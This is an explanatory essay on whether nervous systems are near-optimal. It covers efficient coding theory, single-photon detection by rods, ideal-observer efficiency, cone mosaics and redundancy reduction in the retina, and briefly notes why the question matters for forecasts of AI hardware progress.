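# Is the brain near-optimal, and does that limit what machines can do?

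## What would it mean for a brain to be near-optimal?

The claim that a nervous system is near-optimal means that it comes close to the best achievable score on a stated objective, under stated constraints and for the inputs the animal encounters. The objective might be the number of bits an eye sends to the brain each second, or the smallest movement a fly can detect. The constraints might be energy, space or the noise in living cells. Two families of theory make such claims about brains. Efficient coding, which the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961, holds that sensory neurons carry as much information about natural input as their limited resources allow. Wiring economy holds that the layout of brains saves nerve fibre.

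Biologists care because such a theory, if true, lets them derive the structure of a nervous system from a principle. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why forecasters of artificial intelligence care. If the brain falls about a millionfold short of the practical physical limits on energy efficiency, hardware can improve by roughly that factor after machines match the brain. If the brain is already near those limits, as Cannell thinks it is, matching it will use up most of the room for improvement, and progress after that should be slow.

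We can't tell from evolution alone whether a brain is near-optimal. Some people find optimality obvious, because evolution has had a billion years to get things right, and others find it impossible, because evolution in a changing environment need not reach an optimum. In *Optimization principles, revisited*, the Princeton physicist Bialek (2026) remarks that evidence about particular cases rarely changes minds on either side. Bialek illustrates the difficulty with the rod cells of the eye, which can register single photons. This lets an animal look for food and mates in dimmer light, but rods are also among the cells in the body that use the most energy. Nobody knows how to weigh that energy use against the benefit, so nobody can calculate what evolution ought to have produced. Researchers can instead choose a measure of performance, work out the best possible value, and see how close the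 animal comes.

### Neurons, eyes and ears

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives input on branching fibres called dendrites and sends output along a longer fibre, the axon, whose tips connect to other cells at synapses. Most neurons signal along the axon with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. A spike occurs when ion channels, protein valves in the cell's membrane, open and let charged atoms through. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so it conveys information through their number and timing.

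In the human eye, about 100 million photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals. Layers of cells behind them combine and compare those signals, and about one million ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, send the result to the brain as spikes. Their fibres form the optic nerve. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, treat the reduction from an average of a hundred receptors to one fibre as the basic reason to expect compression in the retina. Most of the fibres lead to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, where other neurons pick up the signal and carry it to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head.

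Hearing begins in the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear that separates sound by frequency. Each place along its length vibrates most for a particular pitch. Hair cells turn the vibration into electrical signals, and auditory nerve fibres carry spikes to the brainstem, where some neurons compare when a sound reaches each ear. Further relays, including the thalamus, lead to the auditory cortex.

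The standard description of a sensory neuron is its receptive field, the pattern of light or sound that changes its response. Many ganglion cells in the retina have a centre-surround field, in which light on a small disc excites the cell and light on the ring around it inhibits the cell. The simplest formula for the response is r = φ(K·x), where x lists the brightness at each point of the image, K gives each point a weight, and φ replaces negative results with zero, because a cell cannot fire a negative number of spikes. If the centre has a weight of 1 and each of eight neighbouring points has a weight of −1/8, a lone dot of brightness 8 on the centre produces a response of 8, and an evenly lit patch of brightness 8 produces no response. The formula is an approximation, and Virgili and Marre stress that it fails even in the retina when the stimuli are natural scenes.

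### Information in bits

Efficient coding uses the units of Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, in which an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise. *Principles of perceptual representation*, a textbook chapter by Gershman, gives the example of an animal that meets a predator with probability 0.001. Seeing the predator carries about 10 bits, and not seeing it carries almost none. Entropy is the average surprise, H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is about 0.01 bits for this animal, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

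Mutual information is the entropy of the stimulus minus the entropy that remains once the neuron's response is known: I(s; x) = H(s) − H(s|x). If light and dark are equally likely, the stimulus has an entropy of 1 bit. If the neuron's response is wrong 11 per cent of the time, half a bit of entropy remains, so the response conveys half a bit.

Channel capacity is the most mutual information a channel can convey. A neuron with eight distinguishable firing levels has a capacity of log₂ 8 = 3 bits per response and reaches it only if it uses all eight equally often.

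Redundancy is information that several neurons carry in common. If two neurons each perfectly encode the result of the same fair coin toss, each carries 1 bit, but the pair also carries only 1 bit, so 1 of the 2 bits is redundant.

All these quantities ignore how much the information matters to the animal, so a bit about a predator counts as much as a bit about a leaf. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) point out in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* that the basic efficient-coding criterion includes no penalty for misrepresenting the input. They note that this can be seen as an advantage, since the theorist need not guess what the animal cares about, or as a defect, since mistakes have consequences for real animals.

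### The four ingredients of an optimality claim

Virgili and Marre list four things that any version of efficient coding must specify, and the list serves for optimality claims in general:

- an objective, such as mutual information between stimulus and response;
- constraints or costs, such as the energy that each spike uses;
- the statistics of the input, meaning how often each stimulus occurs in the animal's life;
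- a family of allowed designs, meaning the set of ways in which the neurons could turn stimuli into responses.

Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, writes the same idea as θ* = argmax ⟨U(θ) − λC(θ)⟩. Here θ stands for the adjustable features of the design, U for the objective, C for the cost and λ for the weight given to each unit of cost. The angle brackets denote an average over the stimuli and the noise, and θ* is the design with the highest average.

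Insect eyes are a simple example. A compound eye consists of many small lenses on a curved surface, each looking in its own direction. If the objective is sharp vision, the constraint is a roughly spherical head of radius R, and only the lens width d can vary, then the best width balances two effects. Smaller lenses divide the view more finely, since each covers an angle of about d/R. But light spreads as it passes through an opening, and this diffraction blurs the view by an angle of about λ/d, where λ is now the wavelength of the light. The best compromise is to make the two angles equal, which gives d = √(λR). For a head 1 millimetre in radius and light of half a micrometre, the lenses should be about 22 micrometres wide. Barlow tested the rule in 1952 on insects from the drawers of a Cambridge museum and found that lens size does grow with the square root of head size. Bialek adds that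 the rule assumes bright light and slow flight. In dim light a wider lens does better because it catches more photons, and in acrobatic flight motion blurs the image anyway, so smaller lenses don't make it sharper.

A toy model of a neuron shows how far an optimum can move when one ingredient changes. The neuron sends 0, 1, 2 or 3 spikes in each short time window, without noise. The table compares three ways of using those four responses.

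| Share of windows with 0, 1, 2 and 3 spikes | Bits per window | Average spikes per window | Bits minus a charge of 1 bit per spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 8/15, 4/15, 2/15, 1/15 | 1.64 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

Suppose a neuron can respond with zero, one, two or three spikes. If spikes carry no penalty, it does best to use all four responses equally often. If each spike carries a penalty equal to the value of one bit, each response should be half as likely as the one with one fewer spike. A physiologist who recorded that halving pattern but ignored the penalty would score the neuron at 82 per cent of the optimum, when the correct score is 100. Simoncelli and Olshausen give the general result for responses that vary continuously. The best distribution is flat if the response has a ceiling, exponential if its average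 is fixed, and a bell curve if its variance is fixed.

The input matters just as much. Suppose the toy neuron's thresholds divide the brightnesses of a shady wood into four equally common groups. On a beach where every brightness exceeds the top threshold, the neuron sends three spikes in every window and conveys no information.

A design that looks like a mistake under one set of assumptions can be optimal under another. For a pattern that slides past without noise, the exact velocity is the rate at which brightness changes in time, divided by its slope in space, with the sign reversed. Experiments on beetles in the 1950s suggested that insects instead multiply signals from neighbouring points of the eye, so their estimate of speed quadruples when the contrast of the scene doubles, even if the true speed stays the same. Bialek and colleagues asked which estimate has the smallest average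 error when the signals are noisy. Because division magnifies noise, they found that multiplying is the best method when noise is high. They then carried a camera that imitates a fly's eye through the woods and computed the best estimate from the recordings. Over most of the data it again resembled multiplication, although the camera itself was almost free of noise. Virgili and Marre explain that passing shadows and local flicker also change the brightness at a point, and this variation acts as noise for an animal trying to judge its own motion.

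### Trade-offs and the Pareto frontier

The penalty for each spike in the toy example was arbitrary, and for real neurons such penalties are mostly unknown. Economists and engineers can compare designs without them. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that no other design dominates, so switching from one of them to improve one measure makes another worse. In the table, equal use dominates the all-or-nothing pattern in the bottom row because it sends twice the information with the same number of spikes. Equal use and the halving pattern are both on the frontier. Raising the penalty for each spike from zero moves the best choice along the frontier from equal use to the halving pattern.

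*Neural Optimization* (Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with the branches of a single neuron, which must connect the cell body to a fixed set of synapses. Running a separate fibre to each synapse gives the shortest delays but uses the most material, while a single tree with shared branches saves material but makes some signals travel farther. Real neurons from several brain regions and species come close to the best possible trade-offs between delay and material, and different types of neuron strike different balances. Many would not count as optimal if judged on length alone, because shorter layouts are often possible.

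A design's position on the frontier can also be informative. Pallasdies and colleagues describe a modelling study of the brainstem neurons that detect when signals from the two ears coincide. These cells lie near the frontier between performance and energy use, at the end where performance is almost as good as it can be, and they save energy only where doing so does not hurt performance. A different position might suit an animal with a different way of life. Ranking two designs on the frontier requires a judgement about how much each measure matters.

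A system can be near-optimal, scoring within a few per cent of the maximum, without being finely tuned. Bialek and colleagues calculated how much information an array of 1,141 light receptors captures from natural scenes. A perfectly regular grid did best, but over a wide range of conditions receptors at random positions did only a few per cent worse. So the irregular mosaic in the human retina captures almost as much information as a regular grid would. Bialek thinks this supports the idea of optimality, because it means that brains can differ a great deal in detail and all perform close to the maximum. It also means that we can infer little about the work of natural selection from a high score unless arbitrary designs would score badly.

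### Three readings of "near-optimal"

People who call the brain near-optimal may mean that some component reaches a physical limit, that a circuit is the best an animal could have under biological constraints, or that the whole brain is about as good at thinking as anything can be. Writers easily shift from one of these claims to another, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

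The strongest evidence that the brain is near-optimal comes from physical limits on its components. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) reports calculations by the Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and collaborators on how thin an axon can be. Heat makes ion channels flip open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening makes no difference, but at a diameter of 150 to 200 nanometres a single channel can set off a false spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. This limit comes from using ion channels, so it doesn't apply to copper wires.

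The same kind of comparison can be made for a chain of cells. The fly's visual system has an output neuron called H1 that responds when the whole scene moves. Bialek and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck could tell a jump of 0.12 degrees from one of 0.24 degrees about 75 per cent of the time, using a single interval between two H1 spikes. The fly's photoreceptors are spaced about ten times more widely than the difference between those jumps. Photons arrive at random, so each receptor's reading has an error, but H1 pools about a thousand receptors, which reduces the error by a factor of about 30, the square root of a thousand. The smallest jump the light allows H1 to detect is therefore about 0.04 degrees. When the calculation uses the noise measured in real photoreceptors, H1 performs within a factor of two of the optimum for roughly the first 30 milliseconds of its response.

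That result depends on biological constraints, because it takes the fly's lenses and receptors as given. Any claim that a circuit is the best available to an animal depends on such constraints. The claim can be true and still leave an engineer plenty of room for improvement, since an engineer need not accept the same constraints. For example, the camera that de Ruyter van Steveninck's group built to imitate the fly's eye collects orders of magnitude more light simply because it is larger than a fly.

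For the whole brain, there is no agreed score for thinking, let alone a list of permitted designs. The argument in Scientific American rests on convergence. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth observes that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look nothing alike, yet share the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory. The article suggests that this similarity may mean there is little room left for improvement. But all these brains use the same ion channels, synapses and spikes, so the similarity is some evidence against a much better circuit made of neurons, and hardly any against a better one made of something else. Chip designers can also start from scratch, which evolution cannot do, as the developmental neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert says in the same article. Laughlin doubts that brain function has any hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

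Cannell does not defend the sweeping version either. In the discussion beneath *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell replies to one critic that "optimal" needs a specified measure. Another reader had made the related point that a brain could be as efficient as possible with one resource and wasteful with another. Birds, for example, fly a long way on each calorie, but a plane is the better choice for someone who wants to get from New York to London quickly and can buy jet fuel.

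## How close does human vision come to the limits set by light?

In near darkness, an eye's performance can be measured by the faintest flash it can detect, and light itself limits how faint that flash can be. Light comes in indivisible packets called photons. An ordinary lamp emits them at random moments, so two flashes at the same setting rarely contain the same number. If a detector absorbs m photons per flash on average, the probability that it absorbs exactly n follows the Poisson formula, e⁻ᵐmⁿ/n!. The typical scatter around the average is √m, which is 10 photons (10%) when the average is 100 and 2 photons (50%) when the average is 4.

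The number of photons varies randomly from one flash to the next, even when the source is steady. Physicists call this variation photon noise, and better engineering can't remove it because it is in the light itself. If flashes deliver one photon on average, 37 per cent of them deliver none, and even a perfect photon counter would miss those.

### How few photons are enough?

In 1942 Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne used this randomness as a measuring tool. Their observers adapted to the dark, then reported whether they saw brief blue-green flashes of varying strength aimed at a part of the retina rich in rods. According to *Multiplication noise in the human visual system at threshold* (Teich, Prucnal and colleagues, 1982), the seven observers needed between 54 and 148 photons at the cornea, the front surface of the eye, to see a flash 60 per cent of the time. After allowing for light lost inside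 the eye, Hecht's group estimated that the retina had absorbed 5 to 14 of these photons.

Nobody knew those losses accurately, so the group also estimated the threshold, the smallest number of absorbed photons that an observer sees as a flash, from how steeply the chance of seeing a flash rises with its brightness. If the threshold were one photon, a flash would have to become 22 times as bright for that chance to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If it were six, the flash would have to become only three times as bright, because larger counts vary less in proportion to their size. Light lost inside the eye changes the brightness at which the rise occurs but not its steepness. The steepness that Hecht's group measured fitted a threshold of five to seven photons, as Rieke and Baylor (1998) explain in *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina*. Those photons fell on an area containing about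 500 rods. The chance that any two of six photons hit the same rod is only about 3 per cent, so single rods must respond to single photons.

The conclusion that rods respond to single photons has held up better than the estimated threshold of five to seven photons, which assumes that the observer's nervous system adds no noise. Van der Velden ran similar experiments in the 1940s and found a threshold of two, with observers who more often reported flashes that had not occurred. Teich and colleagues later repeated the Columbia experiment and asked observers to be cautious in some sessions and daring in others. Observers needed an average of 147 photons at the cornea when they reported a flash on only 1 per cent of blank trials, but 34 were enough when they did so on 33 per cent. In *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila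 (2017) report that published estimates of the smallest detectable number of absorbed photons range from a few to several tens. Even 30 photons scattered over 500 rods would mostly land on separate rods, though, so the conclusion about rods still holds.

### Recordings from single rods

Direct evidence that rods respond to single photons came in the late 1970s from Baylor, Lamb and Yau. They drew the light-sensitive end of a toad's rod into a tight glass pipette and measured the current flowing into the rod, which is steady in darkness and falls in light. When they repeated a very dim flash, some flashes produced no response, some a response of a standard size, and some a response about twice as large. The proportions matched the Poisson formula for zero, one and two photons. Pugh (2018), in *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, reports that one photon shuts off 2 to 5 per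 cent of the current and that the size of this response typically varies by only 20 to 30 per cent.

Rods also produce false signals. Heat alone occasionally changes the shape of rhodopsin, the pigment that absorbs light, and the rod then responds exactly as it would to a photon. In a primate's rod this happens about once every three minutes. That is rare for a cell with around 100 million rhodopsin molecules, but the eye has about 100 million rods, so it generates some 600,000 false signals a second. There would be many more if the protein did not steady the light-sensitive part of the molecule, which changes shape about a thousand times more often in detergent.

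### The photons that the eye loses

A rod can respond to a single photon even if most photons that enter the eye never affect a rod. *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues, 2024) lists the quantities needed to calculate the losses for blue-green light falling 18 degrees from the centre of gaze. Multiplying these quantities gives the following outcomes for 100 photons that arrive at the cornea, in front of the pupil.

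| Stage | Photons left | Share lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive at the cornea | 100 | – |
| Reach the retina | 45 | 55% |
| Enter the light-sensitive part of a rod | 24 | 46% |
| Are absorbed by rhodopsin | 21 | 16% |
| Trigger an electrical response | 14 | 33% |

Only about one photon in seven produces a signal. The lens and fluids of the eye stop more than half, and nearly half of the rest pass between the rods. The total is uncertain. Rieke and Baylor take human rods to be about half as long and to absorb only 50 per cent of the photons that travel along them, which would cut the total from 14 per cent to 8 per cent. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, use an estimate of about 30 per cent. A camera in their apparatus detected 95 per cent of the photons that reached it.

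Rods are therefore close to the physical limit at registering a photon once it has activated rhodopsin, but the eye as a whole collects much less light than the limit allows.

### Can a person see one photon?

Tinsley and colleagues tested whether people can see a single photon. A dim lamp's flashes may average one photon, but some contain two or three, so they used a crystal that occasionally splits an ultraviolet photon into two less energetic ones. A camera detected one of the two, which showed that the other had been sent towards the observer's eye. In each trial the observer heard two beeps and chose which one had come with a photon. Three trained men completed 30,767 trials, and in 2,420 of them the camera registered exactly one photon. The men chose correctly in 51.6 per cent of those, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

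Even a perfect observer would have scored little better. The partner photon reached the eye in only about 20 per cent of the selected trials. If 30 per cent of those photons produced a signal, the observer had something to see in 6 per cent of trials. An observer who got all of those right and guessed on the others would score 6 + 94/2 = 53 per cent. But the actual result was statistically marginal (P = 0.0545), and none of the three men individually did significantly better than chance. The best evidence comes from the 242 trials in which they felt most confident, where they were right 60 per cent of the time.

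Kilpeläinen and colleagues doubt that people can see a single photon. They recorded from monkey retinas and studied the ON ganglion cells, which fire more when light increases. In their model, these cells respond only when at least two photon signals coincide within a pool of about 2,000 rods. This threshold blocks most single-photon signals, but also much of the noise.

Because of the threshold, a flash in complete darkness has to be fairly strong to be detected. A small difference between two flashes that both exceed the threshold can therefore be easier to notice than a faint flash on its own. Without a threshold, detecting a flash in darkness should always be easier. The researchers tested this on five people, who behaved as the threshold model predicts. They came close to the photon limit when judging which of two dim flashes was brighter, but fell far short of it when detecting a flash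 in darkness.

The same group says it has repeated the single-photon experiment with more trials and found performance no better than chance, but it had not published the full results when its 2024 paper appeared. This makes it doubtful that people can perceive a single photon, even though rods clearly respond to one. The retina therefore looks wasteful at detecting isolated photons but near-optimal at comparing dim flashes, given the photons that activate its rods.

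### Ideal observers and efficiency

Comparisons like these require calculating the performance of the best possible observer, which vision scientists call the ideal observer. *Human efficiency for recognizing 3-D objects in luminance noise* (Tjan, Braje and colleagues, 1995) describes it as ideal in the sense that it makes the fewest errors on average. The comparison only works if the ideal observer sometimes makes errors, so experimenters add uncertainty to the task, for example by adding random speckle to a picture.

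The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the average readings that two stimuli produce, divided by the random scatter in those readings. Statistical efficiency is the square of the ratio between human and ideal sensitivity:

efficiency = (d′ human / d′ ideal)²

Suppose an observer has to say which of two patches is denser, when one contains 100 randomly placed dots on average and the other 120. The number in each patch varies by about 10, so an ideal observer that counts every dot has a d′ of about 20/10 = 2 and is right 92 per cent of the time. A person who is right 76 per cent of the time has a d′ of 1, and an efficiency of (1/2)² = 25 per cent. The ratio is squared because d′ grows with the square root of the amount of evidence. An efficiency of 25 per cent therefore means that the person does as well as an ideal observer that sees only a quarter of each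 patch, which would compare about 25 dots with 30, with a scatter of about 5, and also have a d′ of 1.

Human efficiency can be high in simple tasks. Barlow (1980), in *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions*, found that people detect mirror symmetry among random dots with an efficiency of up to 50 per cent. Barlow took this as evidence against the idea that perception is reliable because its mechanisms are too crude to respond to chance patterns. Van Meeteren and Barlow (1981), in *The statistical efficiency for detecting sinusoidal modulation of average dot density*, asked people to detect bars in which random dots were slightly denser than elsewhere. Efficiency again reached 50 per cent for a single bar, but fell as the number of bars increased.

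Efficiency falls more steeply in depth perception. Harris and Parker, in *Efficiency of stereopsis in random-dot stereograms*, showed each eye a slightly different pattern of dots, so that together the patterns contained a step in depth. Efficiency was about 20 per cent when there were fewer than 30 dots, and dropped to 2 per cent or less as dots were added. Observers were failing to use much of the information in the picture, and random variation in the observers explained almost none of the loss. For comparison, an observer who could use only six dots, however many there were, would have an efficiency of 20 per cent with 30 dots and 2 per cent with 300.

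Separating noise from unused information takes more than one measurement. Pelli and Farell (1999) recommend measuring the weakest visible signal with and without added noise and comparing the results with the ideal. An experimenter can then calculate an "equivalent input noise", the amount of noise in the picture that would impair detection as much as the observer's own noise does, and an efficiency that applies when the added noise is strong.

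People identify small letters from features that are coarse relative to the letter, and large letters from relatively fine ones. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* describes experiments that added noise at different levels of detail to find which level readers rely on. When a letter shrinks to an eighth of its size, its strokes become eight times finer, but the detail that readers use becomes only four times finer. Readers' efficiency rises and then falls as the strokes get finer. Efficiency also drops when a filter leaves only the fine detail of an image. Over an eightfold change in detail, it drops about two- to threefold for letters and between three- and sixteenfold for faces.

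Some errors begin before any neuron has processed the image. Beckmann and Legge (2002), in *Preneural limitations on letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, therefore built an ideal observer that receives the letter only after the display, the eye's optics and the cones have degraded it. A person's efficiency is higher relative to this ideal observer than to one that receives the original picture, because the eye's optical losses now limit the ideal observer too.

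### The cone mosaic and its imperfect lens

Whether we count the eye's own flaws as constraints matters even more for the cones, the receptors we use for daylight and colour vision. Human cones come in three types, most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. S cones make up only about 1.5 per cent of cones at the centre of the retina and 7 per cent further out. The ratio of L to M cones varies from 1:4 to 15:1 among people with normal colour vision.

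Garrigan, Ratliff and colleagues (2010), in *Design of a Trichromatic Cone Array*, asked which mixture of cone types would capture the most information about natural scenes. They used 176 daylight photographs from the Okavango Delta in Botswana as input. They held the three cone types and the light absorbed inside the eye fixed, and varied the proportion of each type. In shady scenes an L or M cone conveyed about 4 bits every 10 milliseconds and an S cone about 3, because the eye absorbs more short-wavelength light before it reaches the retina. Neighbouring points in natural scenes are similar, so doubling the number of closely spaced cones of one type raised the information by only about 68 per cent.

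The eye's lens cannot focus long and short wavelengths at the same time. It usually focuses the long ones, and short-wavelength light spreads about one and a half times as far. Neighbouring S cones therefore receive nearly the same signal, so extra ones add little. In a calculation that included this blur, the best share of S cones was about 6 per cent. Had the lens focused all colours equally well, it would have been 39 per cent, far more than any human retina has. The ratio of L to M cones hardly mattered, which fits the wide variation in that ratio between people.

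The human cone mosaic is therefore near-optimal for conveying information about these scenes through a human lens, but a different mosaic would be better if the lens's blur were corrected. The proportions of cone types also make little difference, since an array with 90 per cent L cones conveys only 10 per cent more information than one with 90 per cent S cones. But Garrigan and colleagues argue that even small advantages add up over many generations.

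The L to M ratio can affect some tasks even when the score for total information is flat across ratios. *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming* reports that when tiny coloured flashes were aimed at patches of retina with different local ratios, the ratio affected both how well people detected the flashes and what colour they called them.

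## Why should an eye remove redundancy from what it sends to the brain?

Much of the light that reaches an eye is predictable. If one point in a scene is white, the point beside it is probably white too, so an eye that sends both brightnesses in full repeats some information. In the 1950s, soon after Shannon published information theory, the psychologist Fred Attneave and, independently, Horace Barlow suggested that the senses remove this repetition.

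Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, measured the repetition in a picture with a guessing game. The picture showed a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk, against a white wall. Attneave divided it into 4,000 cells and asked people to guess each cell's colour in turn without seeing the picture, trying again after every mistake. Random guessing among the three colours would produce about 4,000 mistakes, but six people made only 13 to 26 each. Attneave estimated that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits of information, out of a possible 6,340.

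The mistakes clustered at the edges of objects, especially at corners. Attneave concluded that most of the information lies there, and drew a recognisable sleeping cat by joining 38 points where its outline bent most sharply.

An ink bottle on a desk is an unusually simple scene, but photographs of natural scenes are also highly redundant. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, cites an experiment in which people filled in missing points of such photographs, which gave a redundancy of 50 to 75 per cent. Early studies of television signals put the figure above 90 per cent, according to Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*

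### Barlow's proposal

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that relays along a sensory pathway recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He compared a relay to a newspaper editor who asks whether each item is news. A morning paper need not report that the sun set last night, because its readers already know. Similarly, a relay can respond to common inputs with few or no spikes and to rare inputs with more spikes.

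In Barlow's example, two fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two others, X and Y, leave it. Suppose B rarely fires without A. The table uses invented frequencies and pairs the most common input with the output that has the fewest spikes.

| Input | Share of moments | Spikes in | Output | Spikes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 80% | 0 | Neither X nor Y | 0 |
| A and B | 10% | 2 | Y alone | 1 |
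| A alone | 9% | 1 | X alone | 1 |
| B alone | 1% | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average falls from 0.30 to 0.21 spikes per moment, and no information is lost because each output corresponds to exactly one input. Fibre X now fires whenever A and B differ, so its activity reflects a relation between the inputs. Barlow therefore predicted that sensory neurons would often respond to fairly complex features of a stimulus. He also predicted that the code would change when the frequencies of the stimuli changed.

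Saving capacity matters most where a pathway narrows, as it does between the eye's 100 million photoreceptors and the million fibres of the optic nerve. Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, add that the nerve has little room for more fibres and that spikes use a lot of energy.

The cell counts probably exaggerate this bottleneck, though. Barlow points out that photoreceptors are much slower than nerve fibres, and that only a small proportion of photoreceptors work within their useful range in moderate or bright light. The narrowing also varies across the retina. *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems* (Doi and Lewicki, 2014) reports that macaque monkeys have about one cone per ganglion cell at the centre of gaze and about 25 in the periphery. So at the centre, the argument for saving capacity in daylight has to rest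 on each fibre's limited range or on a bottleneck deeper in the brain. Atick cites old estimates that people take in only 40 to 50 bits of visual information a second, while the photoreceptors collect more than 5 million.

### Using every response level

Even a single neuron wastes capacity if it uses some of its response levels much more often than others. Laughlin (1981), in *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, studied this problem in the fly's compound eye. Large monopolar cells in the eye respond to contrast, which is the difference between the brightness at a point and the average around it, divided by that average. If such a cell is too sensitive, many different contrasts produce the same maximum response. If it isn't sensitive enough, most contrasts produce only a few low response levels.

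The best response to a contrast c depends on how often smaller contrasts occur:

response(c) = maximum response × share of natural contrasts below c

A contrast that is larger than 30 per cent of natural contrasts should produce 30 per cent of the maximum response. Every tenth of the response range then covers a tenth of the contrasts the fly sees, so the cell uses all its levels equally often. The response curve is steepest around the most common contrasts, where the cell can distinguish small differences.

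Laughlin measured contrasts in dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, and recorded how the cells responded when a light suddenly brightened or dimmed. The responses lay close to the predicted curve. The match is impressive because the curve was calculated from the scenery alone. The calculation assumes bright light, so that noise is small. It also doesn't penalise large responses, whereas Barlow's relay uses its outputs unequally because it has to limit how many spikes it sends.

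### Removing the overlap between neighbours

Unequal use of response levels usually creates less redundancy than dependence between responses. Atick calculates that in written English, unequal letter frequencies account for a redundancy of about 15 per cent, and the dependence of each letter on others adds about 55 per cent. In images, the corresponding dependence is between neighbouring points.

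Take two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂. Suppose that their brightnesses, measured from the average, are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve) with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.2 bits, so two fibres that each carried one pixel would send those 1.2 bits twice. The eye could send a sum and a difference instead:

s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

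The sum s has a variance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the difference d has a variance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. They are uncorrelated, which for Gaussian signals means they share no information. The brain could still recover both pixels by adding and subtracting s and d. At the same fine precision, the sum needs about 0.5 bits more than a single pixel and the difference about 1.7 bits fewer, which saves the 1.2 bits of information that the two pixels share.

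The difference now varies so little that it uses only a small part of its fibre's range. Dividing each signal by its standard deviation gives both a variance of 1. This completes the whitening and amplifies the difference more than four times as much as the sum.

If we mix the two whitened signals again, by taking their own sum and difference and dividing by √2, we get two new outputs:

1.94x₁ − 1.22x₂ and 1.94x₂ − 1.22x₁

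These outputs are also uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Each is excited by one pixel and inhibited by its neighbour, which is a two-pixel version of the centre-surround receptive field.

### Why noise changes the best code

Barlow's 1961 argument ignored noise, but photons arrive at random, so every pixel's reading is noisy. Suppose the noise in each pixel has a variance of 0.01 in bright light. In light a hundred times dimmer, its variance is 1 relative to the same signal. The table shows the variance of the signal and the noise before and after whitening.

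| | Signal | Noise in bright light | Noise in dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, before whitening | 1.9 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Difference, before whitening | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sum, after whitening | 1 | 0.005 | 0.53 |
| Difference, after whitening | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Whitening leaves the total signal at 2 but makes the total noise about five times as large. This does little harm in bright light, because the difference still contains ten times as much signal as noise, but in dim light the noise in the difference is ten times the signal.

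The amplification does not change the proportion of noise in the difference, but it fills a fibre of limited range with noise. In dim light the difference carries 0.07 bits about the scene and the sum carries 0.77, so the eye does better to drop the difference and use both fibres for the sum, which pools the light from both pixels. The fibres are then completely redundant, because they carry the same information about the scene, but the brain can average out the noise that each fibre adds. For this reason, Price and Gavornik explain, theorists now usually define an efficient code as one that maximises mutual information between stimulus and response, rather than one that minimises redundancy.

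### From two pixels to natural scenes

A whole image has many more overlaps, but it can be treated as a sum of waves of brightness, from broad gradients to fine stripes. The spatial frequency f of a wave is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. David Field found in 1987 that the power of these waves in natural scenes is roughly proportional to 1/f², so stripes twice as fine have about a quarter of the power. Neighbouring points are similar because the fine waves, which make them differ, are weak. The same rule holds if the image is enlarged or reduced, because every range of frequencies from f to 2f contains the same total power.

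Whitening such an image requires a gain proportional to frequency, f, because multiplying a wave's height by f multiplies its power by f², which cancels the 1/f² falloff in the image's power. But photon noise has about the same power at every frequency, so a gain that kept rising with f would amplify noise most where the signal is weakest, as whitening did for the difference between two pixels.

Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, proposed that the retina whitens its input only as far as noise allows. Atick also gives a simpler version of the theory, in which the eye first smooths the image and then whitens the result. Apart from a constant, the overall gain is

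gain(f) = M(f) / √(M(f)² [R(f) + N²] + N₀²)

Here M describes smoothing by the eye's optics and by a filter that suppresses noise. R is the power of the scene, N² is the power of the photon noise, and N₀² is that of noise added later at synapses. For coarse patterns in bright light, R is much larger than the noise, so the gain is close to 1/√R and rises in proportion to f. For very fine patterns, N₀² dominates and the gain falls with M. The cell therefore responds best to detail of intermediate size and only weakly to even illumination. Converting this gain from frequencies back into positions on the retina gives a centre-surround receptive field.

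As light dims, the signal's power falls with the square of the light level, but the power of photon noise falls only in proportion to it. Given the 1/f² spectrum, the frequency above which noise exceeds the signal falls with the square root of the light level. If the light is a hundred times dimmer, this happens at patterns ten times as coarse. The range of frequencies in which whitening helps shrinks and eventually disappears, leaving a filter that pools light over neighbouring points.

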